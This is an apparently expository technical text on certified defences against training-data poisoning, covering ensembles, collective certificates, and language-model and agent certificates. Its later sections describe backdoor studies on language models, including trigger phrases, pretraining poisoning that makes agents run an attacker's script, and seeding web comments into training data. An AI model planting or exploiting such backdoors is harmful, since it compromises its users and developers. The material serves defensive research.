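The number of test inputs guaranteed to be classified correctly under any single poisoned dataset is at least as large as the pointwise count, because no single dataset can do more damage than the worst dataset for each input. Jia and colleagues, in their work on nearest neighbours, define certified accuracy as the single-dataset number and use the pointwise count as a lower bound on it. Both numbers assume the same threat model, as Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*.

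### Two photographs and one inserted image

Suppose five base models, trained on disjoint subsets, vote on two photographs of cats:

| Base model | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | deer |
| 2 | cat | dog |
| 3 | deer | cat |
| 4 | dog | cat |
| 5 | frog | frog |

"Cat" wins each vote with two votes, while "deer", "dog" and "frog" get one each. It would also win a tie with any of them because it has the lowest class number.

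An attacker who inserts one image can control one model. By controlling model 1, they can change its vote on the first photograph from "cat" to "deer", which then wins 2–1. Model 1 did not vote for "cat" on the second photograph, so the attacker can only move its vote to another losing class, and "cat" wins the resulting 2–2 tie. The same is true of model 2. With control of model 3 or 4, the attacker can change only the second prediction, and with control of model 5, they can change neither.

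One inserted image can therefore change either prediction but not both. Each photograph has a certified radius of zero, so the pointwise certified accuracy at *r* = 1 is 0%, even though the ensemble still classifies at least one of them correctly after any single insertion.

This example needs more than two classes. With two classes and an odd number of models, any two majorities overlap enough that an attacker who can change either prediction can change both. Chen and colleagues illustrate the gap for two classes with three models and three inputs. Each input has a 2–1 vote with a different model in the minority, so an attacker who controls one model can change two of the predictions. The pointwise count is therefore zero, even though the attacker can never change all three predictions at once.

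### The integer program

A collective certificate covers a whole test set. To calculate it, Chen and colleagues look for the single attack that changes the most predictions. With hashed subsets, they can describe an attack by the base models it affects. Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the attacker changes the training data of base model *i*, and 0 if not. For a test input *x* with winning class *w*, the worst-case vote counts after the attack are

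*N′*_w(*x*) = *N*_w(*x*) − Σ *a*ᵢ over the models that voted for *w*,

*N′*_j(*x*) = *N*_j(*x*) + Σ *a*ᵢ over the models that did not vote for *j*.

The attacker's problem is then to

maximise the number of inputs *x* for which *N′*_j(*x*) + *t*_j > *N′*_w(*x*) for some class *j* ≠ *w*,

such that Σ *a*ᵢ ≤ *r* and every *a*ᵢ is 0 or 1.

As before, *t*_j accounts for ties, and a modified example counts as two toward *r*. If the subsets come from several hash functions, the limit *r* applies separately to each function's models.

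An affected model may vote differently on each test input, but the same *a*ᵢ appear in the conditions for every input, so the attacker must use one dataset for all of them. The number of certified predictions is the size of the test set minus the maximum number of predictions the attacker can change. For certified accuracy, the defender counts only inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly.

The program has to account for every rival class. Suppose three classes receive 4, 3 and 3 votes, and the attacker, to change predictions on other inputs, has chosen to affect two models that voted for the runner-up. Those models cannot give the runner-up any more votes, but they can both switch to the third class, which then wins with five. Ghitu and Wicker's adaptation of the program to disjoint subsets covers only the runner-up, so it can miss such attacks and certify too many predictions.

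Chen and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight for anyone who knows only the subsets and the votes. The attacker can insert examples into any subsets, so every combination of models that the program allows corresponds to a possible attack.

Solving the program is NP-hard. There are about 121 billion ways to choose 12 of 50 models, and the most damaging choice depends on how the votes on thousands of inputs overlap. Random subsets make the program even harder to solve, because it then needs a yes-or-no variable for each training example (50,000 for CIFAR-10) instead of one for each of the 50 models.

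### Splitting the test set

To make the problem smaller, Chen and colleagues first set aside the inputs whose pointwise certificates already cover the budget, since no permitted attack can change those predictions. They then split the remaining inputs into groups, solve the program for each group, and add the maxima.

The sum is a valid upper limit on the damage because the best attack on the whole test set cannot change more predictions in a group than the best attack designed for that group. The sum allows the attacker a different poisoned dataset for each group, which is more than a real attacker has but less than a different dataset for each input. If each group contains one input, the sum equals the pointwise count. Larger groups give a tighter bound, but the time needed to solve a group can grow exponentially with its size. For a fixed group size, the total time grows in proportion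 to the number of test inputs.

The table shows how many of 10,000 predictions are certified with hashed subsets when the budget is 5% of the number of models. The Electricity data is about whether the price of electricity goes up or down.

| Dataset | Models | Pointwise | Full program | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 9,599 | 9,718 | not needed |
| Electricity | 20 | 9,858 | 9,915 | not needed |
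| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 9,576 | 9,726 | 9,666 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 8,221 | 8,393 | 8,694 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 7,685 | 7,744 | 8,137 |

On the Bank data, a budget of 5% is a single insertion or deletion, so the attacker can alter only one of the 20 models. Pointwise certification leaves 401 predictions vulnerable, but altering the most damaging model can change only 282 of them. This reduction of 119 could not have been much larger. A vote among 20 models that one change can overturn is split either 10–10 or 11–9, so the average model is on the winning side in 50% to 55% of these votes. The most damaging model must be on the winning side at least as often as the average, so it can change at least 200 predictions.

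On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, splitting adds 473 certified predictions to the pointwise count. The number of predictions that are both certified and correct rises from 6,305 to 6,490, so certified accuracy improves by less than two percentage points.

### Why splitting beats the full program

If the solver finishes, the full program certifies at least as many predictions as any split of the test set. The solver finished within about 100 seconds on the Bank and Electricity data but ran out of time on the two image datasets. Chen and colleagues allowed two seconds per vulnerable input, or about an hour for the 1,779 vulnerable images in the CIFAR-10 experiment with 50 models.

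A solver that stops early returns the best attack found and an upper limit on what any attack could achieve. Only the upper limit is safe to use in a certificate, and for a large unfinished problem it may be far above the true maximum. With the same time per input, the limit is much closer to the true maximum for a small group, and this gain outweighs the loss from giving the attacker extra datasets. Running the full program for longer helps little, because the number of certified predictions grows roughly with the logarithm of the time.

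The best group size depends on the budget. When Chen and colleagues compared group sizes on CIFAR-10 with 50 models, groups of 75 did best at a budget of 5% and groups of 200 did best at 40%. Small groups help very little at large budgets because a large budget can often change nearly every vulnerable prediction in a small group.

At the smallest budget on Fashion-MNIST, the full program did better than splitting, even though the full program did not finish. Both methods give valid certificates, so a defender can run both and keep the higher number.

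For the smallest budgets, a defender may not need a solver. A budget of 5% of 50 models, if rounded down, is two changes, and there are only 1,225 pairs of models. Checking every pair against the votes on all test inputs would take little computation and give the exact maximum. The results for 50 models at this budget therefore probably understate what a collective certificate can achieve.

### Why the gain fades

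On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, the gain from splitting changes with the budget as follows:

| Budget as a share of *M* | Pointwise | With splitting | Gain | Share of vulnerable predictions saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,221 | 8,694 | 473 | 26.6% |
| 15% | 6,067 | 6,686 | 619 | 15.7% |
| 25% | 4,229 | 4,826 | 597 | 10.3% |
| 35% | 2,635 | 2,995 | 360 | 4.9% |
| 45% | 978 | 996 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 39 | 39 | 0 | 0% |

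As the poisoning budget grows, the share of vulnerable predictions that the collective certificate saves falls from the start. The number saved starts to fall later, because a larger budget also makes more predictions vulnerable.

Chen and colleagues explain the decline by the number of possible attacks, which grows so quickly with the budget that one of them is likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions at once. A larger budget also lets the attacker affect more models than are needed to change a close vote. In a 26–24 vote between two classes where the winner also wins ties, for example, the attacker needs two of the winner's 26 models. With a budget of two, both affected models must be among those 26, but only 27% of pairs meet this condition. With a budget of 12, more than 99.9% of the possible choices include at least two of the 26, so an attacker who chooses models to suit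 other inputs will almost always change this prediction as well.

At a budget of half the models, only a unanimous vote can have a pointwise certificate, and collective certification adds little. With 50 models, the full program certifies 40 predictions instead of 39 on CIFAR-10 and 329 instead of 308 on Fashion-MNIST. With random subsets, the gain disappears at a smaller budget. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, the collective certificate raises the number of certified predictions from 2,737 to 3,621 at a budget of 5%, but certifies none at 10%.

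The speed of the decline varies between datasets. At a budget of 25%, the collective certificate saves 4.6% of vulnerable predictions on the Bank data with 20 models but 23.9% on the Electricity data. Ghitu and Wicker applied their version to 20 language models voting on the first piece of text in an answer, in batches of 100 prompts. For Gemma2-2B, it raised the certified share from 45.2% to 54.4% at five changes but gave no gain at nine.

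### Collective certificates without black-box votes

The program still assumes that an attacker who changes one training example can choose a model's answers on all 10,000 test inputs. This is a stronger form of the unit-cost assumption than a pointwise certificate uses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring how the base models behave is a limitation. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* removes the assumption, but only for one test input at a time.

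The gap between pointwise and collective certificates can be much larger when the method follows how each change affects a model. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) calculated both certificates for single, infinitely wide networks trained on graphs. Both are exact, so their difference comes almost entirely from treating test inputs separately. On a citation network with two classes of papers and 20 labelled examples, the pointwise certificate guaranteed no predictions against four flipped labels, while the collective certificate guaranteed more than 40% for every network compared.

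The gain did not fade steadily there either. Allowing a fifth flip lowered the certified share by only 0.8 percentage points for two of the networks. Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know why this plateau occurs, but it may be because flips that push predictions towards one class leave the predictions already in that class unchanged. Vote counting cannot account for such a limit, because it assumes an affected model could make opposite mistakes on different inputs.

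Jia and colleagues use a limit of this kind for radius nearest neighbours, where the voters are the training examples near a test input. They group test inputs with different predicted labels. Each training example has only one label, so removing it can take a vote away from the predicted class of at most one input in the group. Suppose two inputs each have a lead of five votes and the attacker can modify three training examples. The three new versions can reduce each lead by at most three, so the attacker must remove the other two votes per input by taking away old versions. Changing both predictions would therefore take four removals, but the attacker has only three, which is enough to change either prediction alone. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, certifying in groups raised certified accuracy by 15.1%, which may account for most of the method's advantage over bagging.

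### When the pointwise number is the right one

A collective certificate limits how many predictions an attacker can change but does not show which ones. In the Bank experiment, any single attack would leave 119 of the 401 vulnerable predictions unchanged, but none of the 401 is safe from an attacker who targets it specifically. For someone applying for a loan, or a spammer trying to get one message past a filter, only the pointwise radius of that input matters. If the attacker has ten messages and needs just one to get through, the defender has to look at the smallest radius among the ten.

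The collective number also depends on the test set, because adding or removing inputs changes which attack is best. Chen and colleagues suggest using all the images that a model classifies at once or, if requests arrive a few at a time, all its past predictions. The certificate assumes that one trained ensemble answers every request. If the defender retrains regularly and the attacker can make *r* new changes each time, the defender needs a separate certificate for each round, because the limit of *r* changes applies to each round separately.

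## Certificates for generated text, graphs and other kinds of data

So far, each base model has voted for a class, and the attacker has changed whole training examples. Vote counting also works for other kinds of data and output, as long as the defender knows what counts as one change, how many base models it can affect, and what the models vote on.

| Kind of data | One change | What it can reach | What the vote decides |
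|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Inserting or deleting a training example | One model | The next piece of text |
| Graphs | Flipping a label, or inserting or deleting an edge | One model | The class of a node |
| Data split by feature | Altering one feature in any number of examples | One model | The class of an input |
| Prediction sets | Inserting or deleting a training or calibration example | One model or one calibration subset | Which classes belong in the set |

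### Why certifying each token separately is unsound

A language model writes text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the prompt and the text so far. Tokens are words or parts of words. Ghitu and Wicker train each base model on its own disjoint subset and let the models vote on every token. The ensemble adds the winning token to the text, and all the models continue from there.

Choosing a token is a classification problem with about 50,000 classes, so a defender could calculate the usual radius for each token. But each radius holds only if the earlier tokens stay the same, because the models vote on how to continue a particular text. If an attacker changes the second token, the original vote count for the fifth no longer applies.

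Suppose the first five tokens of an answer have radii of 8, 6, 9, 3 and 7, and the attacker makes five changes. The first token cannot change, so the second vote starts from the same text and its radius of 6 is valid. The same is true of the third token. The fourth token may change, so the radius of 7 no longer guarantees that the fifth token stays the same. The certified radius for a stretch of text is therefore the smallest radius of any token in it.

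Language models usually choose tokens partly at random. The proof requires deterministic models, so a strict certificate requires those random choices to be fixed too.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker call an answer stable if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens. This strictness matters for laboratory instructions, where 2.2 g instead of 2.3 g may ruin the experiment, but many answers don't need it. Cleaning advice can safely begin with "To" instead of "You", but it must not tell the reader to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas.

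Their second property, validity, means that no attack within the budget can make the ensemble produce an output from a given set of harmful ones. With two classes, stability and validity are the same, because the only way to change the answer is to induce the other one. With thousands of possible tokens, an attacker may be able to change an answer easily but be far from inducing a particular harmful one.

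A validity certificate covers only the outputs in the set. If the set contains "mix bleach with ammonia" but not "combine ammonia and bleach", the attacker may still be able to make the model produce the second wording. Validity is therefore most useful when the possible outputs are few and have a fixed form.

### Targeted Partition Aggregation on 20 votes

For validity, Ghitu and Wicker propose Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), an algorithm that computes how many models an attacker must control to make a chosen token win. Suppose 20 models vote on the token after "Mix bleach with". "Water" gets 8 votes, "cold" 7, "plain" 4 and "ammonia" 1. The stability radius is zero because switching one vote from "water" to "cold" would make "cold" win by 8 votes to 7, though the advice would probably still be safe.

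To make "ammonia" win, the attacker should always take a vote from a token that is in the lead:

| Models changed | Water | Cold | Plain | Ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

"Ammonia" needs five changes, so the validity radius is four. Comparing "ammonia" only with the winner, "water", would give too small a number, because four changes are enough to overtake "water" but would leave "cold" with seven votes.

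The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let *N*_t be the votes for the target token and *N*_j the votes for another token *j*. After *r* changes the target has at most *N*_t + *r* votes, and every token that would still beat it has to lose the excess. Since *r* changes can remove at most *r* votes, the target can win only if

Σ max(0, *N*_j − *N*_t − *r* + *e*_j) ≤ *r*,

where the sum is over all other tokens and *e*_j is 1 if token *j* would win a tie against the target and 0 otherwise. The validity radius is one less than the smallest *r* that satisfies this. It is the largest radius that follows from the votes alone, if one changed example can control a model.

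For a harmful sentence, TPA checks each token with the preceding harmful tokens already in place. An attacker who wants exactly that sentence must win the vote on every token, so one token that the attacker cannot force would prevent it. Ghitu and Wicker instead use the smallest radius of any token, a stricter test which guarantees that the ensemble will not continue the harmful sentence from any point within it.

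### Phrases and conversations

Voting on every token is slow because no model can continue until all of them have voted. In the phrase-level version, each model generates several tokens on its own, and the ensemble then votes on the whole phrase. The certificates work as before, with phrases as the classes.

The disadvantage of voting on whole phrases is that small differences in wording split the vote. Suppose 20 models vote on three successive tokens, and each token wins by 16 votes to 4, with a different four models in the minority each time. If ties go to the leader, token voting certifies six changes. But only eight models agree with the majority on all three tokens. If each minority of four writes its own version of the phrase, the phrase vote splits 8–4–4–4 and certifies only two changes.

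With phrases of five tokens, Ghitu and Wicker found guarantees similar to those for single tokens, and checking validity took about a fifth as much computation. Later phrases had larger radii than earlier ones because the models tended to settle into standard refusals. The stability guarantee can still be no larger than the smallest radius among the earlier phrases.

The multi-turn certificate applies to attacks that have to succeed repeatedly. If a user asks "Are you sure?" after a harmful answer, the attacker fails unless the second answer is harmful too. The attacker must win both votes with the same poisoned models, and may be able to win either vote alone but not both, as with the two photographs in the last section. Ghitu and Wicker calculate this certificate with an integer program based on the one by Chen and colleagues.

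### Results for tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker tested TPA on an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling external tools. They divided 50,000 training examples for 150 tools into 500 subsets of 100. On each subset they fine-tuned, or further trained, a copy of the already trained language model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

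The median radius was 249, or 0.5% of the training data. This is practically the maximum for 500 models, so nearly all the models chose the same tool for at least half of the test prompts. The ensemble picked the correct tool for 67% of prompts, so some certificates may be for incorrect tool choices. The model before fine-tuning picked the correct tool for 40%.

The experiment counted all other valid tool calls as harmful. The easiest target is then the runner-up, so TPA gives essentially the same radius as ordinary vote counting. The result shows how strongly 500 fine-tuned models can agree, but not how much a targeted certificate adds.

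Running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors could bring this back to 0.3 seconds. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models shared the 13 layers below. This made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

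### Results for preference tuning

For longer answers, Ghitu and Wicker again used ensembles of 20 models trained on preference data. They looked at the first token in particular because many attacks on safety training work by turning "Sorry" into "Sure". For validity, the harmful target was the more helpful but unsafe of the two answers in each example. The table gives the results for OLMo-1B, where the last three rows are average numbers of tokens:

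| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stable, majority vote | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| First token stable, run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| Harmful first token ruled out, TPA | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Length of stable text, majority vote | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Length of stable text, run-off | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Length before harmful text is possible, TPA | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

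Even with a run-off, the stability guarantee covers only a few words. Validity lasts much longer, but for one particular harmful answer per prompt.

The gains reported for the multi-turn certificate are probably too large. At nine changes, the reported share of harmful first tokens ruled out rose from 54.8% to 99.0% for OLMo-1B and from 26.2% to 95.5% for Gemma2-2B. The paper correctly explains that the attacker has no further use for models that already vote for the harmful token, but the printed program lets the attacker use only those models. If the experiments followed the printed program, they would have missed most attacks.

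The numbers are also implausible. Suppose 16 of 20 models vote for a safe token and none for the harmful one. An attacker who controls nine models picked at random can make the harmful token win 37% of the time, so an attack designed for other prompts would often succeed on this one too. Chen and colleagues found almost no gain from collective certification at budgets this large.

Ghitu and Wicker also conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which they used in the tool-calling experiment, is much more secure than preference tuning. But the two experiments differ in their tasks, data and number of models, so they cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

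### How many models real attacks would require

A certificate for nine changes is small compared with known attacks on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

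The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning.

Because of the *M*/2 ceiling, a certificate against 250 insertions requires at least 500 separately trained models, and even then the vote must be practically unanimous. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter models on 260 billion tokens, following the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Splitting that data into 500 subsets would leave 520 million tokens for each model. By the same rule, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the original.

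The total training computation need not increase, because each model processes only a five-hundredth of the text. But every base model is much weaker, and the ensemble has to run 500 models for each token it generates. Developers collect more text because models trained on more of it are better. If subsets of a fixed size were instead enough to train good models, a growing corpus would favour the defender, who could add subsets while the number of the attacker's documents stayed at 250.

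The same finding suggests that far fewer subsets could stop this attack in practice. If a defender divided the 260 billion tokens into 20 subsets and 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly among them, each subset would contain 12 or 13. In the experiments, even 100 were too few to affect any of the models tested. An attacker who knew the hash function would have to concentrate more than 100 documents in each of 11 subsets, or over 1,100 in total. Vote counting would certify robustness to at most ten poisoned documents. The estimate of 1,100 is not a proof, because better-designed documents might work in smaller numbers.

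### Later findings on the size of attacks

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies widely with the behaviour and the kind of training. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 23 examples were enough for a reliable backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter model. Guaranteeing that 15 inserted examples cannot change the majority vote requires at least 30 models.

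*SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter agent. In 161 training runs, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors commonly worked from about 1,000 examples, and ruling out an attack of that size by majority vote would require at least 2,000 models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger made the agent download and run the attacker's script. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and then fine-tuned on clean data. Larger models were more vulnerable. With ordinary file paths as the trigger, the agent with 4 billion parameters issued the command to download and run the script at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, compared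 with 13.1% for the agent with 0.6 billion.

That attack used about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack. A single training run with 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger left a backdoor that worked for only 1.4% of prompts. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour that Souly and colleagues tested straight after pretraining, and is not a general threshold.

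Getting 250 documents into a training corpus seems feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting could achieve.

The 500 tool-calling models all started from the same pretrained model, and their certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive clean fine-tuning. All 500 models could therefore inherit the same backdoor and vote unanimously for the attacker's command, which would receive the largest possible certificate.

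### Splitting the labels and edges of a graph

In a graph, such as a citation network of scientific papers, the training examples are connected. Each paper is a node whose features are the words it contains, and each citation is an edge. A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, so changing one edge can affect the predictions for many nodes.

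Gosch and colleagues therefore give every base model all the nodes and their features, and divide only what the attacker can change. Their method divides the labels to certify against label flips, the edges to certify against altered edges, and both to certify against both kinds of change. If it divides only one of these, every model receives all of the other. Flipping a label, or inserting or deleting an edge, then changes the data of one model, while replacing one edge with another can change the data of two.

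The links between nodes do not affect the proof as long as the hash uses only node features, which are trusted under the threat model. For a label, the method hashes the features of its node. For an edge, it joins the features of the two nodes in both orders, hashes each version and adds the results, so the order of the nodes does not matter.

A hash that used a node's number of neighbours would be unsafe, because inserting a single edge would change that number for two nodes and could move all their other edges to different subsets. The certificate also does not apply if the attacker can add nodes or alter their features.

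### Replacing the missing labels and edges

Dividing a graph leaves each model with little to learn from. On Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers in seven subject classes, dividing the labels into 80 subsets reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. With 281 subsets, each model would have only four labels for the seven classes. Dividing the edges into more than 50 subsets left almost no connections between the papers.

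Gosch and colleagues let each model fill these gaps from its own data. For labels, the method first passes the known labels along the edges by repeating the calculation

*S* ← α*ÃS* + (1 − α)*Y*,

where *S* contains a score for each node and class, *Y* contains the known labels, and *Ã* is a scaled table of the edges. With α = 0.9, a node's new scores come mostly from its neighbours, and the known labels keep a weight of 0.1. The method adds the 50 highest-scoring nodes per class to the training labels. It then trains a network on the larger set and adds that network's most confident predictions.

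To add edges, the method trains a network on the sparse graph and connects pairs of nodes that the network confidently places in the same class. It then trains a second network on the denser graph. None of these additions weakens the certificate, because the additions for each model depend only on that model's subset and the trusted data.

With the additions, accuracy without an attack returned to between 70% and 80% in most experiments, and certified accuracy also rose. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, the method guaranteed 66.5% of predictions against flips of 5% of the labels, and 36.2% against flips of 10%. The exact certificate of Sabanayagam and colleagues guaranteed 68.7% and 32.6% respectively, but it only works for infinitely wide networks with few labels.

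A certificate against changes to a graph's edges is useful only if it guarantees higher accuracy than an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges, since no attack on the edges can affect that network. On the citation network Cora-ML, the network without edges classifies 74.0% of papers correctly, and a standard graph network trained on the undivided graph reaches 78.8%, so the margin for improvement is small. On CiteSeer, another citation network, the network without edges was more accurate than the graph network, at 70.4% compared with 67.5%. Gosch and colleagues exceeded the baseline set by the network without edges using 800 subsets, while an earlier method based on partitions stayed below it.

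Protection against both kinds of attack remains weak on small graphs, which have only enough data for about ten subsets. The method also adds labels and edges on the assumption that connected nodes usually belong to the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help once 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

### Subsets of features

Levine and Feizi divide the training examples among the models. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the features instead, so each model sees every example but only some of its features. If an attacker controls one feature, such as the readings of one sensor in a network, altering it in every training example and in the test input can affect only one model.

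The radius is again half the vote margin, but it is now measured in features and covers evasion and backdoors as well as poisoning. The main certificate assumes that the attacker cannot change labels. It gives no protection against an attacker who rewrites all the features of a single example, since that can affect every model. Dividing the data by rows has the opposite weakness, because altering one feature throughout the data can affect every model.

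On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 115 models, each on about nine of an image's 1,024 pixels. The ensemble classified 62.4% of the images correctly and had a median certified radius of 13 pixels. Randomized ablation, the earlier pixel-sampling defence, had a median of 10 pixels and took 5.4 seconds to certify an image, compared with 0.007 seconds for the new method. Randomized ablation protects only against changes to the test image.

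Giving each model pixels spread evenly over the image, instead of pixels picked at random, raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points, probably because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information.

### Prediction sets

Some classifiers return a set of possible classes instead of a single one. Conformal prediction builds such sets so that they contain the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A model scores each class for labelled examples that were not in its training data. These calibration examples determine a threshold, and the set for a new input contains every class whose score reaches it. An attacker can therefore poison the training data, the calibration data or both.

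Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, divide both the training data and the calibration data into subsets. They train one model on each training subset and score each class based on its share of the models' votes. They then calculate a threshold from each calibration subset, which gives several prediction sets for the same input. The final set contains the classes that appear in enough of these sets.

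With 22 calibration subsets and a target of 90%, a class has to appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. This threshold comes from a binomial calculation that treats the sets as independent. An attacker would have to control at least five sets to remove a class that appears in all 22, and at least 18 to add a class that appears in none. The certificates are therefore much stronger against adding classes than against removing them.

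In experiments on CIFAR-10 with these settings, Scholten and Günnemann guaranteed that more than 93% of the prediction sets would not lose a class if four calibration examples were poisoned, and that more than 87% would not gain one if 15 were poisoned. The sets contained the correct class 90.2% of the time.

Poisoned training data is harder to withstand than poisoned calibration data. One poisoned model can change the scores of the new input and all the calibration examples, so the threshold may move too. With 100 training subsets and four poisoned examples, only about 34% of the prediction sets were guaranteed not to lose a class. The sets were also less informative, containing an average of 3.2 of the ten classes, compared with 0.94 in the calibration experiment.
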